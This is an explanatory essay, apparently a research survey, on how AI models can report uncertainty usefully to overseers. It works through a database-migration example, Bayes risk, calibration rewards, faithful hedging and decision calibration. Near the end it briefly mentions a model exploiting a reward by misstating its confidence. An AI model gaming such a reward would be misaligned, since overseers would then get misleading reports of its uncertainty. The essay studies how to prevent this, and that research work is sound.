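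Raiffa and Schlaifer also valued imperfect evidence, such as a survey or test result, by averaging over all the results it could have. A model's warnings are evidence of this kind. Suppose one migration in a hundred is irreversible. If the engineer approves everything, a hundred migrations lose 20 hours on average. Now suppose the model flags eight of the hundred, 10% of flagged migrations are irreversible, and the engineer spends eight hours checking them. The other 92 carry the remaining fifth of the risk and together lose four hours on average, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12. If only 3% of flagged migrations were irreversible, a flag would still indicate three times the usual risk, but it would be worth nothing, because 3% is below the threshold and the engineer should approve those migrations too.

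Neither kind of value can be negative for someone who weighs evidence correctly, because they can always ignore what they learn and act as before. The only reasons to leave a doubt out of a report are therefore that it takes time to read and weigh, or that people don't always weigh evidence correctly. In the example, eight warnings save eight hours, or an hour each, which is far more than the time it takes to read one. A caveat repeated in all hundred reports would save no time, because it wouldn't distinguish the risky migrations from the safe ones, and the engineer would have to read it a hundred times.

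### Why the slow query can wait

The formula for one unknown among several confirms that learning the cause of the slow query would not help the engineer decide. Whatever the cause, the engineer's best action is to check, which loses 1 hour. Both terms of the formula are 1, so the value of learning the cause is zero, even though this uncertainty has twice the entropy of the one about rollback.

This assumes that the cause gives no clue about rollback. It could if the single dissenting report were among the four that mention stale statistics. Taking those few reports at face value, the risk would then be 25% if the cause is stale statistics and zero if it is a missing index. An engineer who learned the cause could approve without a check 60% of the time, saving 0.6 hours on average. One dissenting report is far too little evidence of such a link. Still, a model that leaves out a claim because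 it doesn't directly affect the decision may leave out the best available evidence for a claim that does.

The six-to-four split itself matters to the colleague who has to fix the query. Suppose building the index takes five hours, refreshing the statistics takes half an hour, and the colleague will try the other remedy if the first doesn't help. Starting with the index takes 5.2 hours on average, and starting with the statistics takes 3.5, even though the statistics are less likely to be the cause. If the report named only the most probable cause, the colleague would start with the index. Reporting the split saves 1.7 hours on average, and knowing the cause for certain would save another 0.3.

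### Three ways to group the same reports

The grouping step in semantic entropy also works with tests of sameness other than meaning, and each one corresponds to a different loss function. If the ten reports differ in substance only on the cause and the rollback, the groupings are:

| Two reports belong together if | Groups among the ten | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| They are identical strings | 10 | Lexical |
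| Each entails the other | 3 | Semantic |
| The same action would be best if either were true | 2 | Decision-relevant |

The first grouping suits a reader for whom any difference in wording matters, such as a program that accepts only an exact string. The second suits a reader who will be tested on the content. The third suits the engineer, because every report that describes the migration as reversible supports approving it, regardless of the cause given for the slow query.

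When all the possibilities fall in a single action group, the overseer loses nothing by not knowing how probability is split among them. If action *a\** does at least as well as every alternative *a* under each possibility, so that L(a\*, θ) ≤ L(a, θ) for all θ, then Σ p(θ) L(a\*, θ) ≤ Σ p(θ) L(a, θ) for any probabilities *p*. Moving probability from one possibility to another therefore never makes a different action better.

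The result no longer holds once there is also a possibility in which a different action is best. Suppose rollback can go wrong in two ways. The backup may be missing, which would lose 20 hours, or it may be out of date, which would lose 4 hours while the team re-enters the missing data. The check takes one hour and prevents either loss, so it is the best action in both cases, and grouping by best action puts them together. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that rollback works, in which case approving without the check is best, and a 10% chance that it goes wrong. If the whole 10% is for a missing backup, approving loses 2 hours on average, so the engineer should check. If the whole 10% is for an outdated backup, approving loses only 0.4 hours on average, so the engineer should approve. The best action changes when the chance of a missing backup reaches 3.75%, so the engineer needs to know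 how the 10% is divided.

This is because the two cases favour checking by different margins. Checking beats approving by 19 hours if there is no backup and by 3 hours if the backup is outdated, but approving beats checking by 1 hour if rollback works. The engineer should check if the margins in favour of checking, each multiplied by its probability, add up to more than the margin against multiplied by its own probability. Two possibilities are fully interchangeable only if their margins match for every pair of actions.

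There is nearly always some possibility with a different best action, such as the backup disks failing during the rollback. But a remote possibility can change the decision only if its probability times its margin is large enough to outweigh the other possibilities. Grouping possibilities by best action is therefore a useful first filter. If all the possibilities with appreciable probability have the same best action, a model can leave out the split. Otherwise, it needs to consider the margins.

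### Bayes risk as a measure of uncertainty

Bayes risk, the expected loss from the best available action, puts a single number on all this:

R(x) = minₐ Σ p(y | x) L(a, y)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* ranges over the model's possible answers. With the engineer's losses and a 10% risk, R is 1 hour. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for the right one, R is the share of samples outside the largest group, which is 0.4 for the cause and 0.1 for rollback. Entropy is also a Bayes risk, for a forecaster who assigns probabilities to the answers and loses −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer.

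Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, use Bayes risk to define uncertainty for a particular task. They start with a score for how well one answer would serve if another were correct. A score based on equivalence of meaning gives semantic uncertainty, and other scores give other kinds. They argue that equivalence of meaning is sometimes the wrong score. For example, a model may be certain of its answer but support it with different facts each time. Few of its responses then entail each other, so grouping them by meaning makes the model look as uncertain as one with no information about the answer.

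Wang and Holmes's framework also accounts for the margins. They propose representing an answer by the scores that every possible response would receive if that answer were true, an idea they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage. In the migration example, "no backup" would be represented by the losses from approving and from checking. Two answers that give the same score for every response are equivalent for the task, even if they read very differently.

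Wang and Holmes propose a measure of epistemic uncertainty that has the same form as the value of information. It is the model's current risk minus the risk that would remain, on average, after the model had seen more examples. They note that the answer to a clarifying question could take the place of those examples, which makes the measure relevant to models that ask before they act.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* tests how well such measures work in practice. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) draw 20 samples per prompt and convert each into a simpler structure that suits the task. A trivia answer becomes a label, a list of correct answers becomes a set, and a summary becomes a graph of how the people and things in it are related. They then compute the response with the lowest expected loss, which need not match any of the samples. For example, a model asked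 three times which oceans border the United States might answer "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". If the loss counts every item wrongly included or left out, the best response contains only items that appear in at least half of the samples, so in this example the best response is an empty set.

They tested four Gemma and Qwen models on five kinds of structure. For four of the five, Bayes risk predicted response quality better than established measures, including semantic entropy. On single-answer trivia, the task researchers designed those measures for, it did about as well as they did. The responses also improved. On questions with several correct answers, the average number of errors per response fell from 0.89 with a standard decoding method to 0.73 for the smallest Gemma model, and from 0.58 to 0.53 for the largest Qwen model. When the models gave probability forecasts, Bayes risk was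 sometimes low although entropy was high. This makes sense, since forecasts of 70%, 71% and 72% are different answers but would rarely lead to different choices.

Tomov and colleagues also proved that if there is a single true answer, Bayes risk can't exceed the average loss between the model's samples and that answer. So for the migration, at least four of the ten reports are wrong about the cause of the slow query, and at least one is wrong about rollback. These are only minimums, since nine could be wrong about rollback.

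These experiments support matching the measure to the task, but they score responses by similarity to a reference answer, which weighs errors more evenly than an overseer usually would. Including an item if it appears in half the samples is also an action threshold, and it is right when a false alarm is as bad as a miss. For the engineer, a false alarm wastes 1 hour and a miss takes 19 hours more than checking would have, which puts the threshold at 1/20. A majority vote among the ten reports would return "reversible" and leave out the one doubt the engineer needs to know about. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) points out that the best choice under one way of scoring outcomes may not be the best under another.

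Preparing for the worst case requires no probabilities, but it would lead the engineer to check all hundred migrations, because the worst case for any migration is that it can't be undone. Checking them all would take 100 hours, whereas approving them all loses only 20. Daheim and Gurevych tested a milder version of this rule, which considered only the plausible cases, on models that write tutoring responses and reviews of scientific papers. It could still make the output worse by favouring generic text.

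Bayes risk is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. In preliminary tests by Daheim and Gurevych, a Qwen model asked to predict review scores put almost all its probability on a single score, although human reviewers often disagree about the same paper. Wang and Holmes acknowledge that their measure may do worse than cruder ones if the model is badly miscalibrated. They suggest checking calibration in terms of loss as well as truth. For the engineer's team, this would mean comparing the lost hours predicted from the model's probabilities with the hours actually lost in past migrations.

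### Options that don't exist yet

The calculations so far assume that the overseer knows the options. That isn't always true, and the information people need depends on whether they know their options. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* (2014), Fischhoff and Alex Davis sort decisions into three classes, for which Carnegie Mellon University gives examples. Some people are waiting for a signal to act, as when deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Others are choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments. A third group wants to understand how something works so that they can create their own options.

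The engineer's choice between approving and checking belongs to the first class, and it requires only a rough idea of whether the risk is above or below 5%. The colleague with the slow query has two fixed remedies and needs to know how likely each is to work and how long each takes. But an engineer who wants to redesign the migration needs to know why rollback might fail.

Suppose the engineer learns from the dissenting report that the migration deletes a column that no backup contains. The engineer could then copy the column to another table first, which takes ten minutes and makes the migration reversible. This third option reduces the expected loss from 1 hour to ten minutes, and is worth taking at any risk above 1 in 120. But in a calculation with only two actions, the reason has no value, because an engineer who knows only that the risk is 10% will check anyway. Grouping by best action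 has the same limitation, because it can show that a detail is irrelevant to the listed options but can't rule out that the detail would have suggested a better one.

An agent reporting to an engineer will often know more about the possible fixes than about the engineer's priorities. This seems a good reason to attach a short explanation to any doubt that passes the threshold, but a weaker reason to explain every doubt, since most won't lead to a new option. Fischhoff argues in his essay that decision-makers need the facts and uncertainties that bear on their decisions, and that they can often benefit from the gist without becoming experts. With the gist, they can also choose where they need to know more.

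### What a reader would do and what a reader should do

The "would (or should)" rule in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts much of this in plain language. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenage users, and an August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

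"Would" is a prediction about the reader, and "should" is a judgement about the reader's best action. The migration example shows how they come apart:

| Doubt and reader | Would reporting it change the action? | Should it? | Effect on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, attentive engineer | Yes | Yes | Saves 1 hour |
| 10% risk, hurried engineer who approves anyway | No | Yes | None |
| 2% risk, nervous engineer who checks at any hint of trouble | Yes | No | Wastes 0.6 hours |
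| Cause of the slow query | No | No | None |

Read literally, the "or" makes the rule apply to the first three rows. In the second, the report conveys the uncertainty as intended, but the hurried engineer still loses 2 hours on average, so the remedy is to reword the warning or make the check mandatory. Applying the rule to the third row is harder to justify, because the model would disclose a true fact that makes the expected outcome worse, according to the engineer's own figures.

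Those figures may be too narrow, however, because the 20 hours cover only the engineering team's time, and an irreversible mistake in a live database could also harm customers. If the customers' losses were worth another 180 hours, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the nervous engineer would be right to check at 2%. Whether an engineer should check therefore depends on whose losses count, and a model that doesn't know what the overseer stands to lose can't fill in that column of the table.

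In the same section of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. If hedging a right answer does harm *c* and hedging a wrong one prevents harm *b*, a model should hedge when its chance of being wrong is above c/(c + b). For the rollback claim, an unneeded hedge wastes an hour of checking and a needed one saves 19 hours, so the threshold is again 1/20. A hedge about the cause of the slow query saves the engineer nothing, so it isn't justified however likely the model is to be wrong.

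OpenAI's default style makes such a threshold hard to communicate. Under its October 2025 guidance, models should avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" unless a user or developer explicitly asks for numbers. This suits ordinary conversation, where frequent percentages would be tiresome and perhaps falsely precise. But "I think the team can roll this back" is a natural way to express either a 2% risk or a 10% risk, and the engineer should approve the migration at 2% but check it at 10%.

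## Can models be trained to state their uncertainty accurately, and is that enough?

A number would help the engineer more than "I think", but only if it is accurate. Researchers use two standards of accuracy. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Faithful expression means that the stated confidence matches the model's own output distribution, so a model that describes the migration as reversible in nine samples out of ten should state 90% confidence that it is.

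### Calibrated but unfaithful, and the reverse

Suppose a model reviews 100 migrations and states 90% confidence each time that the team can undo the change. The team can undo 90 of them, so the model is calibrated. Suppose also that the model's sampled reports all agreed about 80 of the migrations, which were all reversible, and split evenly on the other 20, ten of which were irreversible. The model's stated confidence was calibrated but not faithful, because it was 90% for every migration even though the samples contained a good clue to which ones were risky.

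Conversely, a model's stated confidence can be faithful to its output distribution without being calibrated. Suppose a model misreads the same configuration file on every run, and all ten of its reports claim that the team can roll back. "Certainly" then accurately describes its output distribution. But if the claim is false, and the model's other unanimous claims are often false too, its confidence is not calibrated.

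Calibration matters more to the engineer, because the hours lost depend on the database, not on the model's samples. But faithful expression is easier to train, since it requires only the model's own samples, whereas calibration requires someone to find out which answers were right. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between the two in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, and think the right priority depends on the application.

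The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The error is zero for the 100 migrations. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that entropy can't be scored this way because it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. A semantic entropy of 0.47 bits doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. The researchers propose checking instead whether answers with higher uncertainty are worse on average.

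### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same score as a well-founded answer. "I don't know" gets 0, as a mistake does, so guessing never scores lower than admitting uncertainty.

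A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster maximises in expectation by stating its true probability. The best known is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the forecaster does best by stating *p*. Stating any other value adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected penalty.

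Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build this penalty into the reward. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right, and the reward is:

R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

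Damani and colleagues proved that a model can't increase its average reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in them, even though this avoids the penalty. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right receives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, an answer that is more likely to be right always receives a higher average reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36, and one with a 90% chance receives 0.81. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability given to what happened. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

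In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two Wikipedia passages, and for some questions they removed one or both passages so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets it hadn't been trained on, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

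| Training | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other sets | Accuracy on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 39.7% | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 63.0% | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Reward with the confidence term | 0.03 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 56.2% |

On the unfamiliar questions, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while training with the new reward improved it with little effect on accuracy. Training on mathematics instead produced a calibration error on mathematics problems of 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one.

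Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instructions. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the university's own account of the work, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%. That matches the result on HotpotQA, but on the unfamiliar questions the error fell by about half, to 0.21, which means that the stated confidence still missed the actual success rate by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes stated such high confidence in contradictory answers that their probabilities added up to more than 1. An engineer with a 5% threshold couldn't safely use such numbers on a kind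 of database that wasn't in the model's training data.

### Training on a model's own disagreements

A model can also learn to express uncertainty without anyone supplying correct answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers sample ten answers to each question and measure the model's confidence in an answer as the share of samples that don't contradict it. They convert that confidence into words using a table based on studies of how people interpret hedges, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. Another model works the phrase into the answer, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the results. The fine-tuned model then hedges as it writes, without further sampling.

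They measure faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between how certain a claim sounds and how confident the model is in it. They average the gap within each of ten confidence bands, then across the bands, so that a large number of easy questions doesn't dominate the score. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The model that stated 90% for all 100 migrations would get 0.75, because the gap is 0.1 for the unanimous cases and 0.4 for the divided ones.

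OLMo 2 13B, an openly available model, scored 0.52 on a set of trivia questions called PopQA before fine-tuning. Asking it to mention uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.78. After training only on PopQA, the model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. All three sets consist of short factual questions, so the results show little about how the method would work on a long technical report.

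The table of phrases assigns "certain" to every confidence above 0.90, so a model that is 94% confident that the team can roll back would describe this as certain. The engineer would not be told about the 6% risk, which is enough to justify the check. The phrases follow ordinary usage well, but ordinary usage has few words for differences between small risks.

Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on ready-made examples. Their model writes a confidence score after each sentence. The reward is higher if the score matches the share of the model's other samples that agree with the sentence, and it also includes terms for correct answers and for calibration. The "metacognitive feedback" is a further step, in which the model predicts how many of its own scores will match. If the prediction is *F̂* and the true fraction is *F*, the quality of this self-assessment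 is:

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

Among answers that are already more faithful than average, training gives more weight to those with a higher *Z*. Finally, another model turns the scores into hedges that suit the text, so a company could change the style without repeating the training.

They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten tasks, including mathematics and science. Their faithfulness score is a corrected version of the one Eikema and colleagues used, so they also retested the earlier method with it.

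| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Self-assessment made a large difference to Qwen. Without it, Qwen became faithful on PopQA but not on most other tasks. Faithfulness was still 0.82 and 0.83 after the final stage turned the scores into words. Much larger models did worse even with special prompts. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, though neither is among the strongest models any longer.

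This doesn't make the small models better advisers. A model can describe its uncertainty very accurately and still be uncertain about the wrong things. The trained Llama model answered 41% of the questions correctly, while Gemini answered 78%. Gemini's sampled confidence also predicted its mistakes better, with a Brier score of 0.15 against Llama's 0.26. Self-assessment made Llama's score worse than reinforcement learning alone did (0.26 instead of 0.20), but improved Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.19.

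Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, combine the two standards. They sample several answers to each training question and compute the von Neumann entropy of the samples, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning. They then use a smaller set of questions with known answers to convert each entropy into a probability that the model is wrong. The conversion is a logistic curve, so it keeps the questions in the same order of uncertainty. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to state that probability *u* for an answer it has already given. If the target is *t*, the reward is:

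R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

For Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of factual questions, this method reduced the calibration error from 42% to 7.2%, while a reward based on the Brier score reduced it to 15.7%. On school arithmetic, which the model hadn't seen in this training, the errors were 3.15% with this method and 33.3% with the Brier reward. The two methods were about equally good at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. Calibration was probably better with the first method because a target such as 0.3 carries more information than a single answer marked right or wrong.

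The comparison covers only one model and one unfamiliar task. The reward also treats all errors of up to five percentage points alike, so a model whose target is 6% gets the same reward for stating 2%, even though the engineer's threshold is 5%. That mistake would waste little of the engineer's time, but if the migration were irreversible and its failure wasted 200 hours instead of 20, approving it at a 6% risk would waste 11 hours on average.

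### How well hedges track confidence

Without such training, the hedges in a model's answers are a poor guide to its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for models using hedges differently from people but still consistently. A model might use "perhaps" whenever 80% of its samples agree, and a reader could learn that. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's sampled confidence in the sentences that contained it, then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

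The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but this may be partly because its hedges all indicated about the same confidence.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable. For most models, the phrases that went with higher confidence on one set of questions also did so on others, with correlations of about 0.7 or more. But much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge at all. When Liu and Cohan excluded them, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen3 model they tested. So a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

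Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with correctness instead. They asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small model to reproduce the ratings. By this measure, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.48 on a difficult set of factual questions. Telling it to hedge when uncertain reduced the error to 0.34, and asking it to state its confidence as a number reduced it to 0.29. On easier questions, hedges had the lower error, at 0.21 compared with 0.32 for numbers. So although numbers are more precise than words, they aren't always more accurate when a model hasn't been trained to state its uncertainty.

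### Telling the risky cases apart

Accurate confidence may still not help overseers decide which cases need attention. If one migration in a hundred is irreversible, a model that states a 1% risk for every migration is perfectly calibrated. But it would give the same estimate whatever the files contained, so the engineer learns nothing about a particular migration that past records don't already show.

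The model in the earlier example, which flags eight migrations in a hundred, also has a calibration error of zero if it states a 10% risk for those eight and about 0.2% for the other 92, and the figures are right. Its Brier score is only slightly better than the other model's, at 0.0092 against 0.0099, and this small difference barely reflects the eight hours that the flags save the engineer.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) argues that training on each answer separately does too little to teach models to rank their answers well by confidence. The paper studies selective prediction, in which a system answers when its stated confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. It measures coverage at a given risk, the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit.

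A model trained with the Brier penalty did badly on this measure despite its good calibration. Across three sets of mathematics problems, it got 73% of the questions right, but on average it could answer only 0.8% of them with an error rate of at most 5%. This happened because such models mostly state round numbers, such as 0.8 or 0.9. If too many of the answers that share the highest number are wrong, no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. On one of the sets, a model trained only for correctness stated only four different confidence values, and about a third of the answers in its most confident group were wrong.

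Their method, called CARE, scores each answer in relation to others. It works in these steps:

- The model answers a batch of questions several times each, stating its confidence, which gives several hundred answers.
- The software sorts the answers by confidence and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate within a limit. It repeats this for seven limits, from 0% to 25%.
- At each cut-off, a right answer earns a reward for being above it and a wrong answer for being below it. The opposite placements earn penalties, which grow with the distance from the cut-off.
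- Further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised coverage at 5% risk from 0.8% to 42.4% on mathematics. Training on HotpotQA raised it from 34.7% to 74.7% on HotpotQA and from 12.3% to 23.6% on unfamiliar questions. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Results were mixed with a smaller Gemma model. Training it on HotpotQA raised coverage at 5% risk from zero to 58.2% on that set but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.0% on unfamiliar questions.

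These confidence values are good for ranking but may not be probabilities. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest rescaling them with a curve that preserves their order. The engineer would need this step because the engineer's threshold applies to each case separately, and a cut-off that keeps the average error rate at 5% can still admit individual cases with a 15% risk of error.

### What the Brier score averages over

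Even a score that rewards both calibration and ranking may weight an error wrongly, because one score has to work for people with different decision thresholds. Deriving the Brier score from decisions shows this.

Suppose a model states a risk *q* to many readers, and each has to choose between approving and checking. A reader with threshold *c* checks if *q* is at least *c*. We can scale every reader's losses so that a reader loses *c* by checking unnecessarily and, by approving a faulty migration, loses 1 − *c* more than by checking it. For the engineer, whose threshold is 0.05, one unit is 20 hours. An unnecessary check takes 0.05 units, or 1 hour, and a missed fault takes 0.95 units, or 19 hours, more than checking would have.

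Now let the readers' thresholds be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the migration is faulty, the readers with thresholds above *q* wrongly approve it, and the average loss is:

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2

If it isn't faulty, the readers with thresholds below *q* check it for nothing, and the average loss is:

∫ from 0 to q of c dc = q²/2

These are half the Brier penalties for the two outcomes, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over all action thresholds, weighted equally. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) presents this result for medical risk prediction.

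A wrong number harms only the readers whose thresholds lie between the stated risk and the true one, because everyone else makes the same choice either way. The engineer is a single reader at 5%, so the Brier score can be badly wrong about which errors matter:

| Stated risk | True risk | Added to the expected Brier score | What the engineer does | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
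| 2% | 10% | 0.0064 | Approves instead of checking | 1 hour |
| 90% | 50% | 0.16 | Checks, as with the true figure | None |

The error that wastes an hour adds 0.08² to the Brier score, and the harmless error adds 0.4², which is 25 times as much. Training a model to reduce the Brier score therefore rewards it much more for correcting the harmless error. That correction doesn't help the engineer, although it would help a reader with a threshold of 70%.

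According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is an average of this kind, with its own weights on the thresholds. The logarithmic score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that this puts more emphasis on rare events with serious consequences. In the two cases above, the logarithmic score adds 0.084 for the harmful error and 0.51 for the harmless one. That is better than the Brier score, but the harmless error still counts six times as much as the harmful one.

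A developer who knew the readers' thresholds could weight the score toward them. *Weighted Brier Score* proposes this for medical models when doctors agree on the range of risks at which treatment becomes worthwhile. For migrations, a score that covered only thresholds from 0.5% to 10% would treat forecasts of 50% and 90% the same. A developer could even put all the weight on 5%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a score is still proper but can't distinguish two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Training on it wouldn't teach a model to state 60% instead of 6%. That wouldn't matter to the engineer, but a colleague whose check takes ten hours has a threshold of 50% and would need to know whether the risk was 6% or 60%.

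Researchers have begun to design rewards for language models along these lines. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a reward over the levels of risk that users might tolerate. Weighting these levels equally gives something close to the Brier score, and another version gives more weight to very cautious and very tolerant users. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this approach is quite general by proving that the rewards it classes as non-hackable, roughly those a model can't exploit by misstating its confidence, are equivalent to weighted averages over thresholds for abstaining.

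Changing the weights hasn't been enough so far. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the version that emphasises the extremes, and its coverage at 5% risk was zero on mathematics. A perfect forecaster provably gets the best score under any of these weightings, but the models in these experiments are far from perfect, and the weights determine only which errors training penalises most. Neither version was designed for one known threshold, so whether changing the weights would help an overseer like the engineer remains untested.

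### Calibration for a known set of decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, apply the same idea to calibration. They ask for forecasts that nobody in a given set of decision-makers could tell apart from the truth by looking at their average losses. In their notation, *p̂* is the forecast, *Y* is the real outcome, *Ŷ* is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, and δ is a rule that turns a forecast into an action. The forecasts are decision-calibrated if

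E[ L(δ(p̂), Ŷ) ] = E[ L(δ(p̂), Y) ]

for every loss function L in the set and every rule δ that is best for someone in the set. The left side is the average loss that a decision-maker would predict from the forecasts alone, and the right side is the average loss that actually follows.

This gives each member of the set two guarantees. First, members who act on the forecasts according to their own losses do at least as well, on average, as they would by using any other member's rule. If the engineer could save time by using a more cautious colleague's threshold, the forecasts would fail the test. Second, members can predict how much they will lose. An engineer who receives the eight warnings at 10%, and forecasts of 0.2% for the other migrations, expects to lose 12 hours per hundred migrations, including eight spent on checks. If 1% of the unflagged migrations turned out to be irreversible,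 the real loss would be about 26 hours.

The requirement is much weaker than full calibration when there are only a few decision-makers. For example, the engineer has a 5% threshold, and a colleague who would lose 200 hours has a threshold of 0.5%. For these two, the average stated risk has to match the true rate among migrations with a stated risk below 0.5%, and separately among those between 0.5% and 5%. Both of them check whenever the stated risk is above 5%, and the check takes an hour whatever the outcome, so a model could state 90% when the true risk is 50% and still meet the requirement. The forecasts would have to be calibrated in the ordinary sense to cover every possible threshold on a yes-or-no question.

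The approach is most useful when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with their number. Zhao and colleagues proved that the approach needs only a manageable amount of data if nobody chooses among more than a fixed number of actions. They also give a method for correcting an existing model. It repeatedly finds the grouping of forecasts by best action that has the largest average errors, then shifts the forecasts in each group to remove those errors.

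They tested it on a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. In their example, a hospital decides whether to treat a patient. Before the correction, its losses were much higher than the forecasts implied, but afterward the predicted and actual losses nearly matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each, the correction also reduced the average loss slightly, and the model's accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The method helped less on a set of photographs with 1,000 categories. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that decision calibration can take an impractical amount of computation in general, even with only two actions. That difficulty comes from the number of outcomes, so it wouldn't arise for a yes-or-no question such as whether the team can roll back.

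The guarantees hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital couldn't use them to promise any one patient a low expected loss. Nor could the engineer use them to justify approving one particular migration. The model that states a 1% risk for every migration also passes the test, because the engineer who approves everything expects to lose 20 hours per hundred migrations and does lose 20 hours. Zhao and colleagues therefore require forecasts to stay informative as well as calibrated, and their method doesn't increase the average squared error, apart from sampling error.

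Decision calibration also doesn't determine which forecasts belong in a report. A model could accurately state a 40% chance that stale statistics are slowing the query, a 10% chance that the migration is irreversible, and the probabilities of 30 other claims. The engineer would have to read all 32 probabilities to find the one that needs checking.

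## When should a model abstain, ask or hand over instead of reporting doubt?

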